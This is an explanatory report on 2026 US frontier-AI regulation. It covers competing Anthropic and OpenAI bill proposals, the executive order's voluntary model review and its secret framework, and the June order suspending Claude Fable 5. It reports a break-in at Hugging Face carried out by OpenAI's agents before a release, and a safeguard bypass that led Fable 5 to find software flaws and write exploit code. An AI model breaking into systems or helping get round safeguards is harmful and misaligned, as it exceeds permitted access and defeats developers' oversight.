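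Anthropic's later draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, set a narrower trigger for blocking a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

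In June, Anthropic had defined catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material". A risk can be material long before it is imminent. Heron could help an amateur attack a hospital, but the developer's lawyers would argue that the risk isn't imminent if nobody knows of an amateur who plans to do so. A company spokesperson said that the bill represented the June proposals, which is hard to reconcile with the change to imminent risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it would be with no new law. Anthropic soon promised to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

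### What to do when the evaluators run late

A law with a deadline needs a rule for what happens when the evaluators miss it. Automatic release, OpenAI's choice, risks releasing a dangerous model because an office was short of staff. An automatic hold risks keeping a harmless and useful model off the market for the same reason, perhaps for months. A limited extension, which gives the evaluators a fixed number of extra days, reduces both risks without eliminating either.

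Khan (2026) would rather extend the review than release a model automatically. Her commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, takes its title from OpenAI's plan. She points out that automatic release makes the rule weakest when the testers are busiest, and that when the regulator is overloaded, the result is "that the model ships". She values OpenAI's design for preventing a single government censor from blocking a company's release to its customers. But for the worst risks, she thinks the design's drawbacks outweigh this benefit, because neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

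This example uses invented numbers to show what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a finished evaluation would reveal a danger and prevent it, *H* the harm if the model is released anyway, and *c* the loss from each day's delay.

- Automatic release costs *pH* on average.
- An extension of *d* days costs *cd* + (1 − *q*)*pH*, where *q* is the chance that the evaluators finish in the extra time. The model goes out at the end if they do not.
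- A hold that lasts *T* days costs *cT*.

An extension is better than automatic release when the delay costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, or *cd* < *qpH*. Suppose *p* is 2%, *H* is $10 billion and *c* is $5 million. The extension lasts 14 days, with an 80% chance that the review finishes in that time, and a hold would last 60 days.

| Average cost | Automatic release | Extension | Hold |
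|---|---|---|---|
| With these numbers | $200 million | $110 million | $300 million |
| If delay costs $20 million a day | $200 million | $320 million | $1.2 billion |
| If the harm would be $100 billion | $2 billion | $470 million | $300 million |

Each rule does better in one row, so a law could sensibly use different rules for different models. A hold suits a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and automatic release suits a modest improvement on a model that people already use safely. The sums also leave out that the developer bears most of the losses from delay and outsiders bear most of the harm, so developers will tend to favor automatic release more than they should.

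The rule also affects how the agency and developers behave before the deadline. An agency that can hold a model by doing nothing has little reason to hurry, while automatic release gives a developer little reason to answer the evaluators' questions quickly. OpenAI's list of excuses for a missed deadline includes CAISI's "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", and a developer might try to count its own delays as "other constraints". Stopping the clock while the evaluators are waiting for something from the developer would address this.

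### Internal models, small updates and open weights

Both plans are easier to apply to a new model for sale online, such as Heron, than to one that stays inside the company. OpenAI's compulsory evaluation comes before "public release", so a developer could use a dangerous model internally for a year without one. OpenAI would cover internal use through periodic assessments by organisations that CAISI certifies. The government would learn about internal use from these assessments, but they would not stop it.

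Anthropic's proposal goes somewhat further. It would require risk reports to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale, and would let evaluators see the developer's most capable models. The framework refers to models that a developer "deploys internally", so an agency could argue that its power over deployed models extends to internal ones. But the reports would come every six months, and a developer may train and start using a new model well within that time.

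Neither plan would clearly have required OpenAI to tell the government about the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out before any release. OpenAI's plan would require reports of incidents "involving deployed models", which seems to exclude the break-in. Anthropic's definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in might qualify, though lawyers could argue over each part of that definition.

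Developers adjust their models all the time, and nobody wants a 30-day evaluation of each small update. OpenAI asks for "clear thresholds" for re-evaluation but suggests none. Anthropic would require a new system card if a model is materially more capable than any the developer has released before, or if its safeguards are materially weaker than those of an earlier model of comparable or greater capability.

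The wording matters when small changes add up. Ten updates that each make a model 3% more capable make it about 34% more capable. If a 3% gain never counts as material, none of these updates triggers a new card, because each is compared only with the version before it. Gradually weakened safeguards are easier to catch if the model's capability stays about the same, because the tenth version can then be compared with the first. The growth in capability should eventually show up in the six-monthly risk report. A simpler fix would be to compare every update with the last version that an evaluator examined.

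Remedies that come after release are hardest to apply to open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies. Fining the developer or banning its next model still works if the developer does business in the country. Khan adds that incident reporting depends on the developer being able to see how people use its model, which it cannot do once they have downloaded the weights.

Missed deadlines matter more for open-weight models. If CAISI missed its deadline and found a danger a week after release, the developer could still withdraw an online model, but it couldn't recall open weights. That is a strong argument for extending the deadline or holding the release, even in a system that otherwise lets developers release models when an evaluation is late. Anthropic's test of catastrophic risk might also flag more open models, since it counts the safeguards in force and users can remove many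 of them from a model they run themselves.

### What would have to exist first

Khan's broader criticism is that the duties OpenAI lists have to be carried out in sequence, and the early steps do not yet exist. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. OpenAI proposes that CAISI work out the methods with the developers. Khan considers this dangerous because whoever writes the test decides what counts as dangerous, even if the test carries a public body's name.

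OpenAI's proposal also does not define "severe risk", the term it uses to decide what companies must evaluate, and it gives only examples of a "critical safety incident". Khan compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Anthropic's proposal defines both catastrophic risk and critical incidents, so it is closer to something a court could apply. But it does not handle measurement any better, and automated research is one of the four risks it covers.

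Evaluators are scarce as well. Both companies rely on private assessors. Anthropic admits that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", yet would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months. Khan asks why the government should build a private industry to inspect roughly five companies when its own staff could do the work. Government testers would also avoid the conflict of interest of a company paying its own inspector. Anthropic is open to government testing and says the ideal would be a government agency that could do the whole job. For private evaluators, it suggests paying them from a common industry fund and assigning them at random. Its October draft would let developers pay evaluators directly as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

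The most serious timing problem is that if Congress overrides state laws as soon as it passes a federal one, and CAISI needs years to develop its tests, there will be no working rules in the meantime. People would lose existing protections, since California's SB 53 is already in force. OpenAI says that preemption should come "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which could mean after CAISI is ready or only after the law has passed. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law is as strong as its own proposals, and only for the specific functions that Congress takes over. But a law could be that strong and still have no one ready to run the tests. Congress could close the gap by having preemption begin only when the federal evaluations do.

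OpenAI held to its view over the summer. In July, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. He also complained mildly that the government was testing models before deciding how to test them, and asked for a "consistent and repeatable approach".

### The bills in Congress

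On 4 June, the same week as OpenAI's plan, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its budget. Large developers would have had to write and carry out risk management plans before they released new models. In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

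The money might have helped meet OpenAI's condition that CAISI be ready. Khan thinks the main expense is experts, because running a model for tests costs little compared with training it, and the companies can pay experts far more. A House committee separately advanced a bill by Obernolte to put CAISI into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Preemption was the bigger obstacle. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calling it a "non-starter".

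In July, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's figure, and counted later substantial modifications towards the total, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This partly addresses the problem of small updates, at least those that use a lot of computation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as mainly about giving the government information, with an added emergency power. The bill also limited preemption to three functions.

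Progress then slowed. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and new language on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state laws, Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two other safety bills, and that the White House preferred a voluntary accord with the companies.

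*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were under consideration by 4 December. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
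| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release | A licence before release | A power to block, without binding federal standards |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to preclearance. If Heron's evaluators were still working on day 30, the developer would have no licence and would have to wait, unless the law made an exception for missed deadlines. The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with internal use, because government evaluators would test models before the company deployed them even to its own staff. It also has the government do the testing itself, as Khan favoured. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let it ban fully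 automated AI research.

These bills give the government more power than OpenAI wanted, and they put the strongest options from Anthropic's June proposal into legislative text. They also share the problem of readiness. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin, so until then the government would have a veto without most of the testing system meant to inform it.

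Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor in early December. Bills lapse if they do not pass by the end of a Congress, so their supporters will probably have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. The new leaders had not decided who would handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had left open the possibility of a special committee, while some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

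## The voluntary review set up by the 2026 US executive order

None of those bills was law by early December 2026, so frontier developers in the United States faced a review that the president had set up on his own. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the same day OpenAI published its plan for compulsory evaluations. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't impose new duties on private companies unless the president already has the legal power to do so. This one invites developers to take part in the review.

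### The review, step by step

The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), fills three pages, and only section 3 deals with the review of new models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, 60 days to set up this process:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, meaning a set of tests of how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model.
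2. The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to its covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

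The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not meet the order's definition. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) also points out that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision. The agencies need only consult NIST, the parent of the government's AI testing centre.

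The second step is loosely worded. Read strictly, the order has the NSA director determine the threshold but leaves open who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. Tech Policy Press interprets it as giving the director that decision too, which is probably what the drafters meant.

The order also does not specify what the 30 days should produce. The government gets access, but it does not have to finish any tests or recommend anything, and it shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The developer does not have to respond to a bad result or publish it. The order therefore requires less than an ordinary advisory evaluation, in which the developer at least receives the findings.

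Slowing down releases was only part of the order's purpose. Under section 2, agencies are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government now helps choose who gets early access. The order provided no new money for this.

### When the 30 days run

The 30 days in the order refer to access that developers give the government "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", who usually get a model some time before the public does. News reports often described the 30 days as a wait before public release, including Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and Semafor's coverage in the week of the signing. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research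 Service briefing for members of Congress, describes the timing correctly.

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and wants its partners to test it for six weeks before public release. Under the order's wording, the government may have the model to itself for 30 days, until 31 March. The partners' testing would start only then, so the public release would be on 12 May. If the 30 days ran before public release instead, the government could do its work during the last month of the partners' testing, and the model could be released on 12 April.

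The 30 days are a maximum, so officials could finish in three. The order also sets no minimum length for the partners' stage. A developer could release its model publicly the day after its partners received it, in which case the common report would be nearly right. The order has no rule for a developer that skips the partners' stage.

The length of the window changed a good deal before the signing. In May, the White House shelved a draft with a 90-day window, while companies reportedly wanted 14 days. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* describes months of debate inside the administration, and Semafor reported "notable internal pushback" against even the final version.

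The difference between 14 and 90 days is large in this industry. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, on 3 September. A developer working at that speed would have had its next model ready before the government finished a 90-day review of the last one. In a 14-day review, the evaluators would have struggled to do much beyond running tests they had already prepared.

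### The two disclaimers

In section 3(c), the administration promises that the review is voluntary. The clause provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. Officials therefore could not cite the order to require a developer to get permission before launch.

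The promise in section 3(c) limits only what section 3 itself authorises. Agencies keep the powers that other laws give them, which section 5(a) explicitly preserves. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and section 3(c) did not prevent it.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and that courts would have blocked an attempt. If so, section 3(c) gave up a power the president never had. The argument works well against a formal permit requirement, but it is less help to a company that complies with an informal request, because there may be no order for a court to strike down.

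Section 5(c), a routine clause in executive orders, provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer therefore could not sue officials for breaking the order if they kept its model for 45 days or rejected a proposed partner without giving a reason. It also could not sue to enforce section 3(c), even if the voluntary review had in practice become a licence.

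The developer might still have a case under another law, for instance if an official leaked its trade secrets. The order calls for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and precautions against dishonest insiders when the government handles a model. But to rely on those protections in court, a developer would want them in a signed agreement.

### What the August framework contains

The order left the practical details to a "voluntary framework", due by 1 August. The White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with invited companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini's sources also mentioned various smaller firms. Semafor reported that officials told the companies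 the text would not be published, although they planned a public event to promote it.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings, as reported in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk.

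That test differs from the one in the order. A threshold for hacking ability stays fixed until someone changes it, but the state of the art advances with every release, so a model covered in August could fall outside the definition a year later even though its hacking ability hasn't changed. "National security risks" could also extend well beyond hacking, to biology for example. Because neither term is defined, a developer can't tell from the framework alone whether its next model is covered, and has to ask.

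The reported security rules are stricter and more concrete. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limited access for employees. The reports don't make clear whether these are government employees or the developer's own. If they are government employees, the limits would protect the developer from leaks and theft. Limiting the developer's own staff would demand much more of the developer, because the government would be restricting internal use, which neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's June plan clearly allows.

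Officials from several offices take part in the review, so no single agency is responsible for it. This may bring in more expertise, but a developer facing a delay may not know whom to contact. The administration encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models. Officials can learn more from these than from early versions about what the public will get, but developers have less time to fix any problems the officials find.

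### Why open models are exempt

The order's definition does not distinguish between open and closed models. The framework reportedly excludes open models, and it specifies that nothing in it restricts them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) separately reported the exemption.

The exemption is odd if the aim is to prevent harm, since nobody can recall published weights.

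There are still reasons to leave open models out of the review. The best open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so by the time an open model can do something dangerous, defenders have usually had a while to prepare. Many of the strongest open models are also Chinese, and a voluntary American review won't cover them. If the review slowed down only American open models, users might switch to Chinese ones. These arguments are decent for now, but they depend on closed models staying ahead, and they would fail the first time an American company published the weights of a model that was ahead of all others.

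A company might sell online access to a model for six months and then publish the weights. It is unclear from the reported wording whether the model would count as closed during those six months.

### The text is still secret

The White House had not published the framework by early November. More than two dozen organisations, from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked it to do so on 9 September in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about the framework, including which models it covers and whether developers may share a covered model with foreign governments.

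The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), and narrowed its request in mid-September. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

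The government did have to provide an index of the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it. There are 30 records, 60 pages in all:

- The framework itself is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July.
- Another seven-page document is a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, nine days before the signing. The government cites it as the record covering the legal authority for the framework.
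- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The earliest message predates the finished framework by five weeks, so officials were approving partners before they had settled the rules. The government says it is withholding the messages because they draw on confidential customer lists that companies submitted. This suggests that a developer sends in a list of customers and the government replies with the names it has cleared. The order describes this step as collaboration, but if the developer can't give a customer access without clearance, the government can veto early customers.

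The index shows officials deciding who gets a model early, but a developer may still be free to launch to everyone. It therefore doesn't support Protect Democracy's stronger claim that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products.

The index lists only one version of the framework. If officials have amended it since July, they have not announced the change. The closest thing to a public update was a separate pledge on 29 September, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The pledge deals with independent audits and internal controls, and it did not replace the framework or disclose its contents.

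The government's explanations for the secrecy are hard to reconcile. In August a White House official defended it by saying that even if material is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information. Officials may have classified it between August and October, or part of it may have been classified all along. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding it.

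### A test for "voluntary"

A review is voluntary if a company can refuse it without losing anything it was otherwise entitled to. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, refuses the review.

If officials stop inviting the developer to briefings about hackers, the developer loses a favour, but the review is still voluntary. The review is also still voluntary if an agency decides not to buy Heron because it can't tell whether the model is safe to use, since nobody has a right to a government contract and buyers may ask for tests. But shutting the developer out of every federal contract, including those unrelated to Heron, would penalise it for refusing, because bidders are entitled to fair consideration. The Commerce Department would also be penalising the developer if it restricted Heron when it would not have restricted a cooperative rival's identical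 model.

That last comparison is the hard one to make. Officials know less about a model they have not tested, so they might reasonably be more cautious about it without meaning to punish the company for refusing. But an official who did want to punish the company could give the same explanation. Outsiders can tell caution from punishment only if they know what standard the government normally applies, and here the standard is secret.

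On paper the review is mostly voluntary, since a developer that declines loses nothing under the order. The exception is designation as a covered frontier model. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that companies can't opt out of it and that the NSA decides by "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He agreed that giving access is optional.

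The NSA can't easily test an unreleased model that its developer hasn't shared, so an unwanted designation would normally come after release. The order attaches no legal consequences to a designation, but an insurer or a cautious customer might act on one if it became public. The developer would then find it very hard to dispute a score it couldn't see.

### The pressure on Meta

By late June, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to testing, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*. The administration was pressing Meta to submit its models. Meta said publicly that it hoped to sign the agreement soon, as *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported on 24 June.

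It is unclear whether Meta ever signed, but it attended the August briefing and helped shape the industry pledge in September. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about what became the pledge at a White House state dinner the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026).

By the test above, Meta's experience is mild evidence that companies could refuse. Meta held out for weeks after Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May, and no known penalty followed. Repeated requests from officials, even insistent ones made in the newspapers, don't deprive a company of anything it was entitled to. But Meta never refused outright, and its answer came twelve days after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, so it's hard to know how free the choice felt.

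### Powers in the background

A company can feel threatened even if no official has threatened it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a 30-day delay costs a developer $5 million a day, or $150 million in total, and that an order taking its model out of service would cost $2 billion. The developer will accept the delay if it believes that refusing would raise the chance of such an order by more than 7.5 percentage points, since 7.5% of $2 billion is $150 million. Most companies would have put the chance of such an order near zero before June 2026, but after 12 June they had an example of one.

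Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Critics on both left and right concluded that the review was voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called it a de facto involuntary regime of licensing or preapproval. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute used similar words in comments to Semafor. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, treated the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later frontier model.

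Agreement across party lines is some evidence for the critics' view, though they mostly rely on the same two events. The Center for American Progress itself concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If officials acted because a model was dangerous, and would have acted whether or not its developer cooperated, the episode shows that the government has a strong power, but not that it uses that power against companies that decline a review.

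"Licensing" is also not quite the right word, because a licence protects its holder. An airline with a certified aircraft may fly it until someone finds a new problem. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models even though the company had a testing agreement with it. A developer that goes through the voluntary review gets no promise that it can sell the model afterwards, and in that respect the arrangement may be worse for companies than a licence.

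The review is legally voluntary, but leading developers are less free to decline than that word suggests. A company with a modest model can ignore the review without consequence. OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could also legally decline, but each would be taking a risk that it has no good way to estimate. The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern, that the review will have gaps if major developers stay out. The administration can close those gaps by pressuring companies to take part, but doing so makes the review less voluntary.

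### What needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the tests and the threshold classified. The NSA's tests presumably draw on what it knows about real attacks, including unpatched flaws, and publishing them would give attackers that knowledge. Published test questions also tend to end up in training data, so a high score may mean only that the model was trained on the answers. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune its model to score just below it while leaving most of the dangerous ability in place.

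None of this applies to the review procedure, because an attacker gains nothing from learning how long the review lasts, which office runs it or how a developer can propose a partner. As Axios pointed out, the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Policymakers had expected to see the details.

Secrecy gives established companies an advantage, as Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Companies that have read the rules can plan a launch around them, build the secure storage in advance and reserve time for the review, while competitors that haven't must guess what they require. The three laboratories that commented on the draft could also argue for terms that suited them. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that smaller and open-source companies were mostly left out of the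 talks. Some in the industry told Semafor that firms without a briefing might not volunteer, because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

The disadvantage probably affects fewer companies than the critics suggest. Open models are exempt, and companies with less advanced systems seem likely to fall outside the framework. The companies with the most to lose are those whose closed models are about to catch up with the leaders' models. There may be only a handful of them, but they pose the greatest competitive threat to the leaders.

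As a compromise, the government could publish the procedure and classify only the test details. The public text would cover who may apply, what a developer must hand over, when the 30 days start and stop, who makes each decision and what happens after a bad result. It would also give the criteria for choosing trusted partners, without naming any company's customers. The test questions, the scoring and the threshold would stay secret. The coalition does not rule this out, since it accepts in its letter that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

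This would help a newcomer plan, but it wouldn't tell a developer why its model had crossed the threshold. Officials could partly address this by explaining the result to a few of the developer's staff who hold security clearances. A small company may not have anyone with a clearance, so the government would need to offer a quick way to get one. Otherwise, companies that already work with the NSA would regain the advantage.

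## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, three days before the Commerce Department forced them out of service. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work.

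In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak.

A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government knew the launch was coming and did not object. Anthropic says officials explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). An administration official quoted in the same article complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Any approval would have had no legal force, because no law or procedure for giving one existed yet.

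Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already poor. A couple of weeks earlier, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the customer was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing to be threatened.

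### From Amazon's report to the letter

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that his company's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little obvious reason to cause trouble for Anthropic. Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback, according to a person quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Politico's reconstruction of the events of 11 and 12 June. At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

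On Friday morning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles met to discuss the model. Officials then tried to reach Amodei, and they say they heard he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes.

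Amodei joined three calls with about half a dozen officials. He argued that the bypass was specific and less risky than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. The officials had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof". Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". The person close to Anthropic said there was no begging, only a 90-minute deadline to take the models down, with no details of the threat. Axios reported that the company received the deadline in a 1 pm call. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, almost three hours after the deadline would have passed. There was time for both an ultimatum and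 hours of argument, so the two sides may be describing different parts of the afternoon. Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 pm.

### Why a ban on foreigners cut off everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. He did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it did so because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

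Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would not have been enough to comply. The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is not a citizen or lawful permanent resident, which can include someone living in Boston on a work visa. If, to use invented figures, 20 million people used Fable 5 from American addresses and 5% of them were foreign nationals, a nationality check that caught 99% of those foreign nationals would still have left 10,000 using the model without a licence. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report.

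Business accounts were even harder, because Anthropic can see which company is paying but not always who is using the account. Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, has some developers who are Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The ban also cut off UK AISI, which was still evaluating the models.

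Anthropic's own foreign staff also needed a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that shutting everyone out may also have served a political purpose. A total outage certainly drew more attention than a partial one would have. But the order came late on a Friday and carried criminal penalties, and a total outage was the only sure way to comply with it for Fable 5. Compliance is a slightly weaker explanation for Mythos 5, because Anthropic knew who its few customers were and could have asked each to keep foreign employees away from the model.

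During the outage, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). With a few weeks' notice of the order, Anthropic could perhaps have kept the model running for Americans who were willing to prove their status.

### How serious was the flaw?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws, though its safeguards should have stopped it from doing so. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

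Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had separately reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It described the flaws in the report as few, minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic did not mention the exploit code in that statement, but acknowledged it on 30 June. By then it had properly tested other models, and three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

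Anthropic says a bypass can be real but harmless because its classifiers block many requests that are probably innocent, as well as those that are clearly dangerous. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets requests within the margin past the classifiers, but not clearly dangerous ones. Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

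Officials thought the flaw was far worse. Former White House AI chief David Sacks defended the decision the next day, saying that the bypass broke through the guardrails between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports him saying that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" when he declined. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" and reports that the workaround opened up the model's full hacking abilities.

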